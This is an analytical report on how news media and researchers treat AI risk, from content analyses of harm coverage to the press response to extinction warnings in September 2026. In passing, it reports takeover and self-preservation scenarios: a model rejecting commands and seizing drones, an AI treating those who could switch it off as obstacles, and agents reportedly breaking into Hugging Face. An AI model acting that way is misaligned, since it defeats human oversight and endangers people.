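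The results of the adversarial collaboration, a harder test, count against Field's explanation. Its sceptics studied the subject for weeks and could state the concerned group's case well, but barely changed their estimates. Ordinary machine-learning researchers, most of whom have never looked into the subject, might react differently from superforecasters chosen for their doubts. But unfamiliarity doesn't reliably produce low concern among researchers either. AI Impacts' respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. In Field's own sample, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which means many had reached something like the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

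The most concerned people in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with the standard concepts of machine learning. A sceptic would make the same mistake in reverse by concluding that fear comes from not knowing how the systems work.

The UCL survey suggests that, across the field as a whole, the division is better explained by what researchers expect AI to become. Of those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The doubters were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Yet the researchers who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to share the accelerationist view that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

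## Which AI risks do news outlets report?

Most news about AI risk concerns harms that are already happening or easy to picture, such as lost jobs, fraud and fake images. In one large international sample of AI articles from January 2022 to October 2024, extinction and loss of control came up in about 3% of all articles and about 7% of those that mentioned any harm from AI. The sample covers the period of the 2023 extinction warnings but ends before those of September 2026.

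Figures like these come from content analysis, in which researchers choose a set of articles, define what they are looking for, label every article and count the labels. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), for example, three graduate students read 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded 40 features of each article, including whether it focused more on AI's benefits or its costs. The researchers also checked whether the students labelled the same articles in the same way. Agreement was generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

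### How a language model counted the harms

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had tens of thousands of articles to analyse, so they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. They searched GDELT, a project that indexes online news around the world, for 40 terms, such as "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "ChatGPT", drawn from New York Times articles and a database of AI failures. The search returned 921,057 links to English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They discarded sites that only republish press releases or other outlets' stories, which left 178,172 links. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of these, from 115 outlets, because the other pages had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up form.

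GPT-4o first identified 20,935 articles that described a good or bad effect of an AI system on people or society. It then summarised each harmful effect in one sentence, which gave 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. Finally, it assigned each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. An article counts towards a category if it mentions at least one harm of that kind.

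The researchers checked GPT-4o's lists of harms against their own reading of 50 articles, and 48 of the lists were sound. For the other two tasks, they labelled 300 examples by hand and calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses true cases or reports false ones. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at spotting articles that described effects and 0.90 at sorting harms into categories. These scores are high enough for comparing broad categories, but too low to give much weight to a gap of one or two percentage points.

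About 40% of the articles mentioned a harm. Another 27% described effects of AI but no harmful ones, and the remaining third described no effects. The table gives each category's share of the articles that mentioned a harm. The columns add up to more than 100% because many articles mentioned several kinds of harm.

| Category | All six countries | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
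|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
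| Privacy and security | 15% | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

Part of the top category's lead comes from its breadth. It covers lost and worsened jobs, inequality, the devaluing of creative work, concentrated power, reckless competition between developers, weak regulation and environmental damage. The lowest-ranked category, "Human-computer interaction", covers only overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency.

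Environmental damage makes up very little of the total, even though the category's name includes it. In an overlapping sample from the same researchers, only 1.9% of articles about AI harms mentioned it. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found the same neglect in stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026. About 10% of all stories mentioned AI and 2% mentioned climate change, but only about 0.05% mentioned both.

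The 31,252 articles were only 17.5% of the links that remained after filtering, and free sites are over-represented among them. Few articles came from outlets that charge readers, although the Washington Post supplied 503 articles about harms and the New York Times 366. Papers funded by subscriptions may well cover AI differently from sites that depend on clicks. The sample also ends before AI companies' own staff began to campaign publicly in large numbers, so it reflects the first two years after ChatGPT more than the news today.

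### Differences between countries

South African outlets wrote more about socioeconomic harm than those in any other country studied, and Israeli outlets wrote the least. British and Australian outlets covered misuse slightly more than socioeconomic harm. The share of coverage about discrimination and toxic content was highest in Israel and South Africa, which Allaham and colleagues tentatively link to conflict in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid. The differences between countries were statistically significant for six of the seven risk categories, all except privacy and security.

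But the test can't separate differences between countries from differences between newsrooms. The Daily Maverick supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, the Jerusalem Post 190 of the 266 Israeli ones, and the Times of India and NDTV together three-quarters of the Indian ones. The gap between 45% in South Africa and 25% in Israel is therefore largely a gap between two publications, and may have nothing to do with apartheid or war.

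National differences are still plausible. Weili Wang and co-authors compared AI coverage in Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022 and found that each country's journalists projected national priorities, hopes and fears onto the technology. Nielsen describes their study in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an overview for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The study covers a longer period, but most of it was before chatbots.

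### Left and right in the American press

Allaham and colleagues classified the 69 American outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news sources on a scale from left to right. Outlets on the right mentioned misuse in 43% of their articles about AI harms and socioeconomic or environmental harm in 26%. Outlets on the left mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm slightly more often than misuse, at 36.7% and 36.2%. The researchers present this as a difference in priorities, but only the outlets on the right showed a large gap between the two categories.

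Concern about socioeconomic harm also doesn't fall steadily from left to right. Centre-right outlets had the highest share, 40%, but about four-fifths of the articles in that group came from Forbes and Fortune, business magazines that naturally write about jobs and markets. The "right" group is also small and unusual. Of its roughly 460 articles, about 430 came from five conservative sites: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. NewsBusters, which supplied a quarter of the group's articles, exists to expose what its editors consider liberal bias in the media. The group doesn't represent the whole conservative press, let alone conservative opinion.

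Outlets on the left and right wrote about AI misuse more than centrist outlets did, and each side cast its political opponents as the culprits. Outlets on the right warned that the government would "make AI woke" or use it to remove conservative opinions from the internet. Those on the left warned that AI might "push far-right agenda on social media" or help conspiracy theorists spread false claims of voter fraud.

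The discrimination category also combines different concerns from the left and right, so the totals alone could suggest a shared worry. Discrimination was most common in right-leaning coverage, at 36% of articles, compared with 25% on the left. Conservative sites complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police arrested after facial recognition wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

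Allaham and colleagues see signs of polarisation here. The pattern resembles partisan sorting, since the harms outlets report and whom they blame line up with ideology, but a single snapshot can't show whether the gap is growing. They offer the politicised phrases as examples and did not count them. GPT-4o summarised the harms instead of quoting them, so some of the wording may be the model's and not a journalist's. The two ends of the political spectrum hardly differed on misinformation (22% on the left, 21% on the right), and outlets on both sides worried about elections.

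Earlier British research found a different divide. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute reported that right-leaning outlets emphasised investment, automation and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. A few years later, two other researchers found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI. Conservative politics therefore does not automatically lead outlets to write about "woke" AI, as American conservative sites did.

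### How often extinction appears

None of the seven MIT categories covers extinction alone. Takeover by a hostile AI falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also includes chatbots that make mistakes and programs whose decisions nobody can explain, so the category's 19% figure greatly overstates coverage of extinction. Within this category, outlets on the left tended to report that AI was unreliable, for instance that people could easily get round ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while those on the right concentrated on dangerous abilities, including the possibility of AI wiping out humankind.

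*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, an earlier paper by the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used much the same method over the same months, but in 27 countries and with different categories. Its "existential risks" included human extinction, the loss of control over AI systems and AI that works against human interests. Of 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, 7.2% mentioned one of these risks, compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and bias. The 7.2% is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 that the team retrieved. The team concluded that existential risks were "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of AI news.

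Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and European outlets more often than North American ones (9.0% against 6.7%). African outlets mentioned them least often. The figure of 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania probably means very little, because the team had hardly any articles from those outlets. Three out of 13 would give that percentage.

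GPT-4o was also less accurate at this version of the task, with an overall F1 score of 0.60. The researchers therefore kept only the six of the 12 categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the examples that people had labelled. It may still have missed up to 30% of the harms that belonged under existential risk. But it also put some harms in the wrong categories, which would push the share for existential risk up. The true share could be a few points higher or lower than 7.2%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 51% for societal risks.

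News outlets mentioned extinction even less often before ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues found it in only a few of the 208 articles they studied. The articles almost never used the words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and journalists who did use them tended to criticise them as hype. Mass unemployment was mentioned only five times. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough.

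Extinction does not seem to have dominated the news in early 2026 either. CARMA, which measures media coverage for public relations clients, analysed 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) lists the 16 storylines it followed. "AI as an existential threat" was one of them, but the four most prominent were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. Ethical concerns made up 32% of the objections to AI and job losses 13%, while monopoly power, military use and privacy made up 8% or 9% each. The "ethical concerns" category is too vague to be very informative, and it may include some worries about losing control.

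Regular readers can become familiar with a subject even if few stories cover it. Suppose someone reads 30 news stories a day and 10% of them, or three, mention AI, as Simon's count suggests. If 2.8% of AI stories raise existential risk, the reader will come across the idea that AI might escape human control roughly once every twelve days, or about 30 times a year. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different years and different sets of outlets.

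### Does the press sell AI or spread panic?

Media scholars tend to complain that journalists repeat companies' claims about AI and so help to sell their products. At least for the years before ChatGPT, the evidence supports this complaint better than it supports the belief, held by many people in the technology industry, that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, once called AI coverage "sensationalised crap".

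Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, who reviewed 30 studies and found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In the British study of 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that journalists treated AI more as business news than as science and seldom included critics' views.

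Articles tend to be more favourable when they quote only sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of these articles mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted no source with a stake or cited nobody. This does not prove that the sources caused the favourable tone, because the topic may determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one covering a wrongful arrest will probably call a lawyer. In 21% of the articles that quoted only interested parties, costs still outweighed benefits, usually because the journalist had added their own criticism.

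Headlines from after ChatGPT's release give more support to the complaint about panic. Early research on British headlines about generative AI, which Nielsen also discusses, found that they swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". A headline has room for one claim, and the calmer material usually comes further down, so a study of headlines will tend to find more drama than a study of whole articles. Headlines still matter, though, because many people read nothing else.

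Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* accuses journalists of passing on extinction warnings while rarely telling readers about the billionaires who had financed the organisations behind these warnings, such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether sources had a stake in an AI product, but not who funded campaigners against AI risk, so their figures can't show whether reporters scrutinise one kind of interest more than the other.

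Depending on the sample, coverage can support either the complaint that the press promotes AI or the complaint that it dwells on AI's drawbacks. In 2021 and 2022, 58% of the Wall Street Journal's AI articles mainly stressed benefits and 27% mainly stressed drawbacks. At the Washington Post, the figures were 29% and 50%. Findings also depend on how researchers define hype. Vicsek and colleagues define it as extravagant optimism and found little of it. Other scholars also count extravagant fear, so they would classify a column predicting that machines will overthrow us as hype, while Vicsek's team would not.

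Coverage of AI incidents can also appear to rise or fall depending on whether one counts articles or calculates their share of AI news. The OECD's *AIM*, which automatically collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards, shows that incidents are getting more attention but make up a smaller share of AI news. If outlets ran 100 incident stories among 1,000 about AI one year and 300 among 6,000 the next, incident coverage would triple while its share fell from 10% to 5%. A company could complain about the increase and its critics about the fall. The mix of incidents also changes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and finds that some gained a growing share of attention while others declined or fluctuated.

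João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They think "mediated technological drama" describes the coverage better than "hype". The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes this drama as a struggle over AI between governments, companies, experts and citizens, in which journalists also take part. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable but its consequences as undecided.

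This account explains how one article can frighten readers while also making AI seem powerful and resistance seem pointless, as when it reports that AI is coming whatever anyone does and might be as dangerous as the atom bomb. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists have served the interests of big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The second point is more a political judgement than a finding. The study is also an interpretation of three prestigious newspapers, so it can't show how common this kind of drama is elsewhere.

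Coverage had become less favourable by 2026, according to Sanchis. Among the articles CARMA analysed, the positive share fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. Chief executives still supplied almost half of the commentary and generated the most positive coverage, which supports the scholars' complaint about who gets to speak. The new negative stories were mostly about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and the use of AI in war. The press was therefore becoming more critical of AI months before the extinction warnings of September, mainly for reasons other than extinction.

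## How did the press cover the extinction warnings of September 2026?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Within days, television anchors in Britain and the United States were asking guests whether AI would kill everyone. Reporters quickly confirmed that more senior people at the company shared Coxon's fear. They found out much less about whether AI companies had behaved recklessly, or how an AI system could wipe out humanity.

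### From one post to the Senate

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that those developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive interview with him.

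Two of his colleagues backed him the same night, and Axios reported all three statements the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising very capable AI, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be the most worried. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low". PinkNews included this caveat in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), but many shorter reports left it out.

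Coxon's post had 70 million views by the time PBS discussed it on 9 September. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the figure at 142 million a day later. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported the views as "more than 100 million people", but the number of people was probably a good deal smaller, because X counts repeat views by the same user. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

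Politicians reacted within about 36 hours. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slowdown the same day and postponed his company's stock market flotation until 2027. On 14 September President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown as a "hoax". Two days later Geoffrey Hinton spoke at a briefing for senators at the Capitol.

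Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, so he attributes the reaction to timing rather than to a new argument. Hinton left Google in 2023, when most people still found chatbots astonishing, but by September 2026 large majorities of Americans opposed new data centres near their homes. Hubinger's public support also mattered, because companies usually distance themselves from an employee who leaves in protest. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, adds that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the website of another company, Hugging Face, which made it easier to picture AI going rogue.

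Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named the "availability cascade". Someone sees a claim in their feed, then hears it from a senator, then from the singer Sheryl Crow, and each repetition makes the claim seem more plausible although nobody has added evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

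### What happened to the number

The statements that started the story differed in their outcomes, dates and probabilities.

| Speaker | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, in the widely quoted passage | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Above 10%, as a personal estimate |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly the next few years | None |

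Some reports combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher saw a more than 10% chance of extinction by the next football World Cup. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the summer of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is constant, but nobody could work out his figure for 2030 from what he wrote.

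Unlike most of the coverage, the same article compared the estimate with other forecasts. It cited the superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%, and interviewed Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but also that forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". Readers who reached the middle of the article would have been better informed than those who read only an accurate report of Hubinger's post.

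Press coverage could also present a personal estimate as a company's. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying "we think" the chance was above 10%. Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill all humans, but "I personally" about the number. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, Mark O'Connell (2026) attributed the 10% estimate to Coxon and wrote that Amodei publicly agreed with it. Coxon may have given such a figure in an interview, but Amodei's answer on CNN was more guarded than O'Connell suggested.

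The BBC seems to have noticed the problem of attribution. The Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline carried what looks like an early version of the BBC's report, which began by saying Hubinger had warned that "there is" a greater than 10% chance. Another version on the same site opens by saying that "he believes there is" such a chance. It also notes that Hubinger did not explain how AI could wipe people out. But it describes the debate as "shifting from whether it truly poses a risk to how big that risk is", although many researchers still dispute that AI poses a risk.

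### What the interviewers asked

On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he agreed that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity, perhaps within ten years. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes his answer at length. Hinton said the risk was very hard to estimate because people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. He considered 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. When he confirmed that she had understood the figure, Derbyshire replied, "Wow... oh my God."

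Those last few seconds were shared much more widely than the caveat. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Hinton's 10% figure but left out his remark that nobody knows how to estimate it. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected reactions to the clip, including one from a viewer who took an anchor "breaking character" as proof that the danger was real. But an interviewer's surprise is not evidence of how dangerous AI is, and Hinton had been voicing the same fear since 2023.

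Derbyshire went on to ask how AI could kill everyone. Hinton said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating, so she asked again for a single example. He then said AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design biological and computer viruses, and carry out cyberattacks. In the published exchanges she did not ask how any of these would kill every human being, or where the 10% came from. She also did not question an apparent tension in his answer. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is not obvious why 1% is foolish and 10% is reasonable. Hinton could have replied that ruling a danger out takes more knowledge than leaving it open.

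Much of the rest of the interview received less attention. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that Hinton's timeline had shortened from 30–50 years to "perhaps ten, perhaps less". He wanted governments to regulate AI and thought rival countries could cooperate on it, as the United States and the Soviet Union had on avoiding nuclear war. He did not want to halt development, and he praised what AI could do for medicine and education.

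Natalie Kitroeff asked Coxon the same question on the New York Times podcast *The Daily*. According to the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, Coxon admitted that "the concrete scenario is actually a tough question", then suggested that a future version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could hack into a military drone and use it to kill people. Zuckerman was struck by how hard Coxon found it to describe a scenario, and thought this one would require the US government to make armed drones accessible over the public internet.

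Even if the scenario were realistic, it would explain a massacre but not human extinction. Coxon argued more broadly that AI systems do things for reasons people don't understand, and that this could harm humanity in a highly automated world. Safety advocates often add that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict a single move. That is a fair reply to a demand for details, but it assumes that AI will be far more capable than people and that this would allow it to defeat humanity outright.

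Kitroeff and Derbyshire had asked a good question, because whether an AI could manage to kill everyone was one of the points on which the two sides still disagreed after the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. The answer was vague, so listeners missed the part of the argument that experts find hardest to settle.

CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he honestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to a Fox News column, which an Argentine site reprinted in Spanish, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Coxon had been criticising the dynamics of the whole industry, not Anthropic. He also said there was some chance of things going wrong, but that it was "not that high".

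Two parts of that answer needed a follow-up question, but the column doesn't quote one. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Either his estimate had fallen, he was now talking about a narrower outcome, or he doesn't consider 25% high. Coxon's post had also said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly", which on any ordinary reading criticises Anthropic. Ramkumar, who had interviewed Coxon, partly supports Amodei. He told PBS that Coxon was "not knocking Anthropic" in particular but had concluded that competition prevents any company from building such systems safely.

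### Reports that explained the danger

Some journalists set out the argument themselves instead of leaving it to their guests. Geoff Bennett of PBS told viewers that people who speak of a 10% risk mean a chain of events involving a much more capable system, not a chatbot that is out to kill everybody. Ramkumar then described a chain in which a model learns to train itself, grows more powerful, and then learns to reject human commands. It gains control of machines such as drone swarms or robots, and might decide that its objectives don't require humans. He stressed that the people giving this warning did not necessarily consider this outcome likely.

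Bennett also asked about motives, including the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to shape regulation in their favour, and he raised the downsides of regulating too aggressively. The seven-minute interview covered a lot, but it included no one to say which step in the argument was weakest. The only guest worked for the newspaper that had broken the story and was explaining his own scoop, so he was poorly placed to question its importance.

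Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided the danger into people using AI to make weapons and people losing control of AI. The distinction is useful because the first danger doesn't require AI to act against human wishes. Infobae quoted Rebecca Willett, a University of Chicago professor, who thought a person using an AI tool was the more likely cause of a biological attack.

The clearest account of why a machine might turn against people came on 26 September, almost three weeks after Coxon's post. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported that Hinton worries about subgoals, the steps an AI works out for itself on the way to a goal that someone has given it. For example, a very capable system told to finish a project whatever happens may work out that it cannot finish if someone switches it off, and begin to treat the people who could do so as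 obstacles. This requires only a goal and too little concern for human welfare, not malice. Most of Field's respondents barely knew this idea, called instrumental convergence, so newspaper readers could not be expected to fill in this explanation themselves.

### Too little proof, or the wrong experts

In his post, Coxon reported that people who build AI fear it, accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, and warned of what superintelligence could do. Much of the argument over the coverage comes from treating these three claims as one.

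Journalists checked the report, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it publicly. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Journalists were more critical of the accusation. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring warning signs, and named no project that anyone could shut down. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Some outlets still called him a whistleblower, including Megyn Kelly's site in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026).

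Forlini's objection is strong against the accusation but weaker against the forecast, because no leaked email could prove what a system that doesn't yet exist would do. She also saw some value in the post. Coxon had left before his Anthropic shares vested, which makes greed an unlikely motive, and a vague statement might make it easier for other researchers to speak up without having to prove everything.

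Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed at how little journalists had examined where the claims came from. He thought they assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. He argued that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objected that industry insiders got a respectful hearing whether they were enthusiastic or terrified, while critics got no such hearing or were put in a "sceptics box".

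Ball is right that building a model doesn't make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. But he is unfair to *Newsnight* when he writes that Derbyshire could respond "only" with her stunned exclamation, leaving out the two questions that followed it. His broader charge is also less true of some coverage. PBS raised the suspicion of self-interest on the first day, PinkNews quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall's remark that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", and The Irish Times asked a philosopher whether the numbers meant anything.

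The technology writer Karl Bode was angrier. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), published on 14 September, he argued that the press's obsession with doomsday distracted people from a deadlier problem, the collapse of the agencies that are supposed to regulate business in the public interest. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he accused the press of telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. That caricatures the better reports, since PBS, Axios and the BBC all made it clear that the warnings concerned future systems. Bode's first argument is harder to dismiss, because even accurate coverage can draw attention away from other problems.

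Conservative critics thought the press had hidden how junior Coxon was. He had worked at Anthropic for about four months, and The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* complained that the Wall Street Journal did not mention this until its tenth paragraph. The detail belonged nearer the top, since readers might otherwise take him for an Anthropic veteran. But The Daily Wire also claimed, without giving evidence, that he had "clearly" joined the company intending to quit, and it dismissed his expertise even though he had worked on leading models for three years.

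Others thought the alarm was overdue. Axios founders Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but considered it reckless to ignore people who work with models the public has not yet seen. The Irish Times called Coxon's post an act of "public service and conscience". The journalist Richard Deitsch, reacting to the *Newsnight* clip, compared the situation to a five-alarm fire and asked whether anyone in power would wake up.

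Media criticism programmes and columns were more restrained. The public radio programme *On the Media* devoted its 19 September edition to what *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (On the Media, 2026) describes as a "feverish debate". In the Irish Times media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) judged that the coverage had left people "uncomfortably short on answers". That verdict fits the interviews, since audiences could learn from them that Hinton, Hubinger and Coxon were afraid, but not how to judge whether the fear was justified.

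### Fox News before and after the "hoax"

The Fox News column that quoted Amodei was fairly balanced. The columnist thought the number of stories had created a sense of imminent crisis, although most outlets had not joined the pessimists. He doubted that reporters who cover everything from politics to war could assess a threat that the technology industry itself disagreed about. But he considered the danger more than theoretical and thought the industry needed some federal regulation. Bret Baier, one of the network's main news anchors, had also interviewed Coxon.

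Several of the network's opinion hosts took a harder line after Trump called the slowdown campaign a hoax on 14 September. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* collected examples from that day and after. Jesse Watters compared the warnings to talk of global warming ending the world, and Ben Shapiro of The Daily Wire also made the climate comparison on his podcast. Laura Ingraham said the warnings reminded her of the first months of "COVID hysteria". On 19 September, Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) accused rival networks of embracing a new form of panic, led by the anchors Savannah Guthrie, David Muir and Tom Llamas.

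The comparison with climate change does little to show that the AI warnings are wrong. It persuades only viewers who already believe that climate scientists raised a false alarm, and The National Memo points out that much of the predicted warming has arrived. But the comparison ties an unfamiliar question to an old partisan one, which is often how opinion starts to split along party lines.

Both main accounts of Fox's coverage come from its opponents. The National Memo is a liberal site that chose which clips to show. The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), which also dislikes the network, condensed 20 hours of Fox programmes from the week ending 20 September in a piece titled *Fox News*. The newsletter's conclusion that Fox defended the AI industry that week is plausible, but neither source counted how often hosts took each side. Conservatives did not all agree with Trump. Cruz had already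 called the risks frightening, and Steve Bannon appeared at a conference with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, to attack the power of technology companies.

### What changed at NPR

Brett Neely supervises much of the AI reporting at NPR, the American public broadcaster. In an October interview, NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*, he said Coxon's resignation had changed the pace of the work, and that listeners and NPR's own news programmes wanted more coverage. But he didn't think it had changed how his team covered the subject.

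His examples suggest that it changed the approach a little. In the week after the resignation, he edited a basic conversation about why people fear for humanity at all, which tried to separate hyperbole from real grounds for concern. His reporter Huo Jingnan then looked into Anthropic and OpenAI's proposal to let independent evaluators test their models before release. The evaluators said they got too little time, and the researchers Huo interviewed all said that test results poorly predict how a model will behave. Huo was checking whether a specific remedy offered by the companies would work, which was the sort of checking Forlini had found missing in Coxon's post.

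Neely also wanted to keep reporting on harms people are experiencing now, not only on "whether or not we're building Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. When the host asked whether his team ever looked like the "doomer desk", he laughed and said the disruption from AI was already visible while many of the benefits were still theoretical. Many scientists and programmers would dispute the claim about benefits. An editor who believes it will struggle to balance frightening stories with hopeful ones, even if he means to be fair.

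His main regret was about an earlier story. When OpenAI first disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, his team took several days to understand how serious the break-in was, partly because the information came out in small pieces. Although the break-in was documented and reporters could trace its consequences, it made less of an impression at first than a resignation post that contained no new facts.

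### Did it last?

Extinction stayed in the news through the autumn, usually in connection with a new event. In October, Hinton told the Guardian that people were creating "alien beings". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) presented this as a reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked Hinton's predictions. The coverage also included at least one concrete proposal, a call by Hinton and 400 other scientists for a global body to contain AI.

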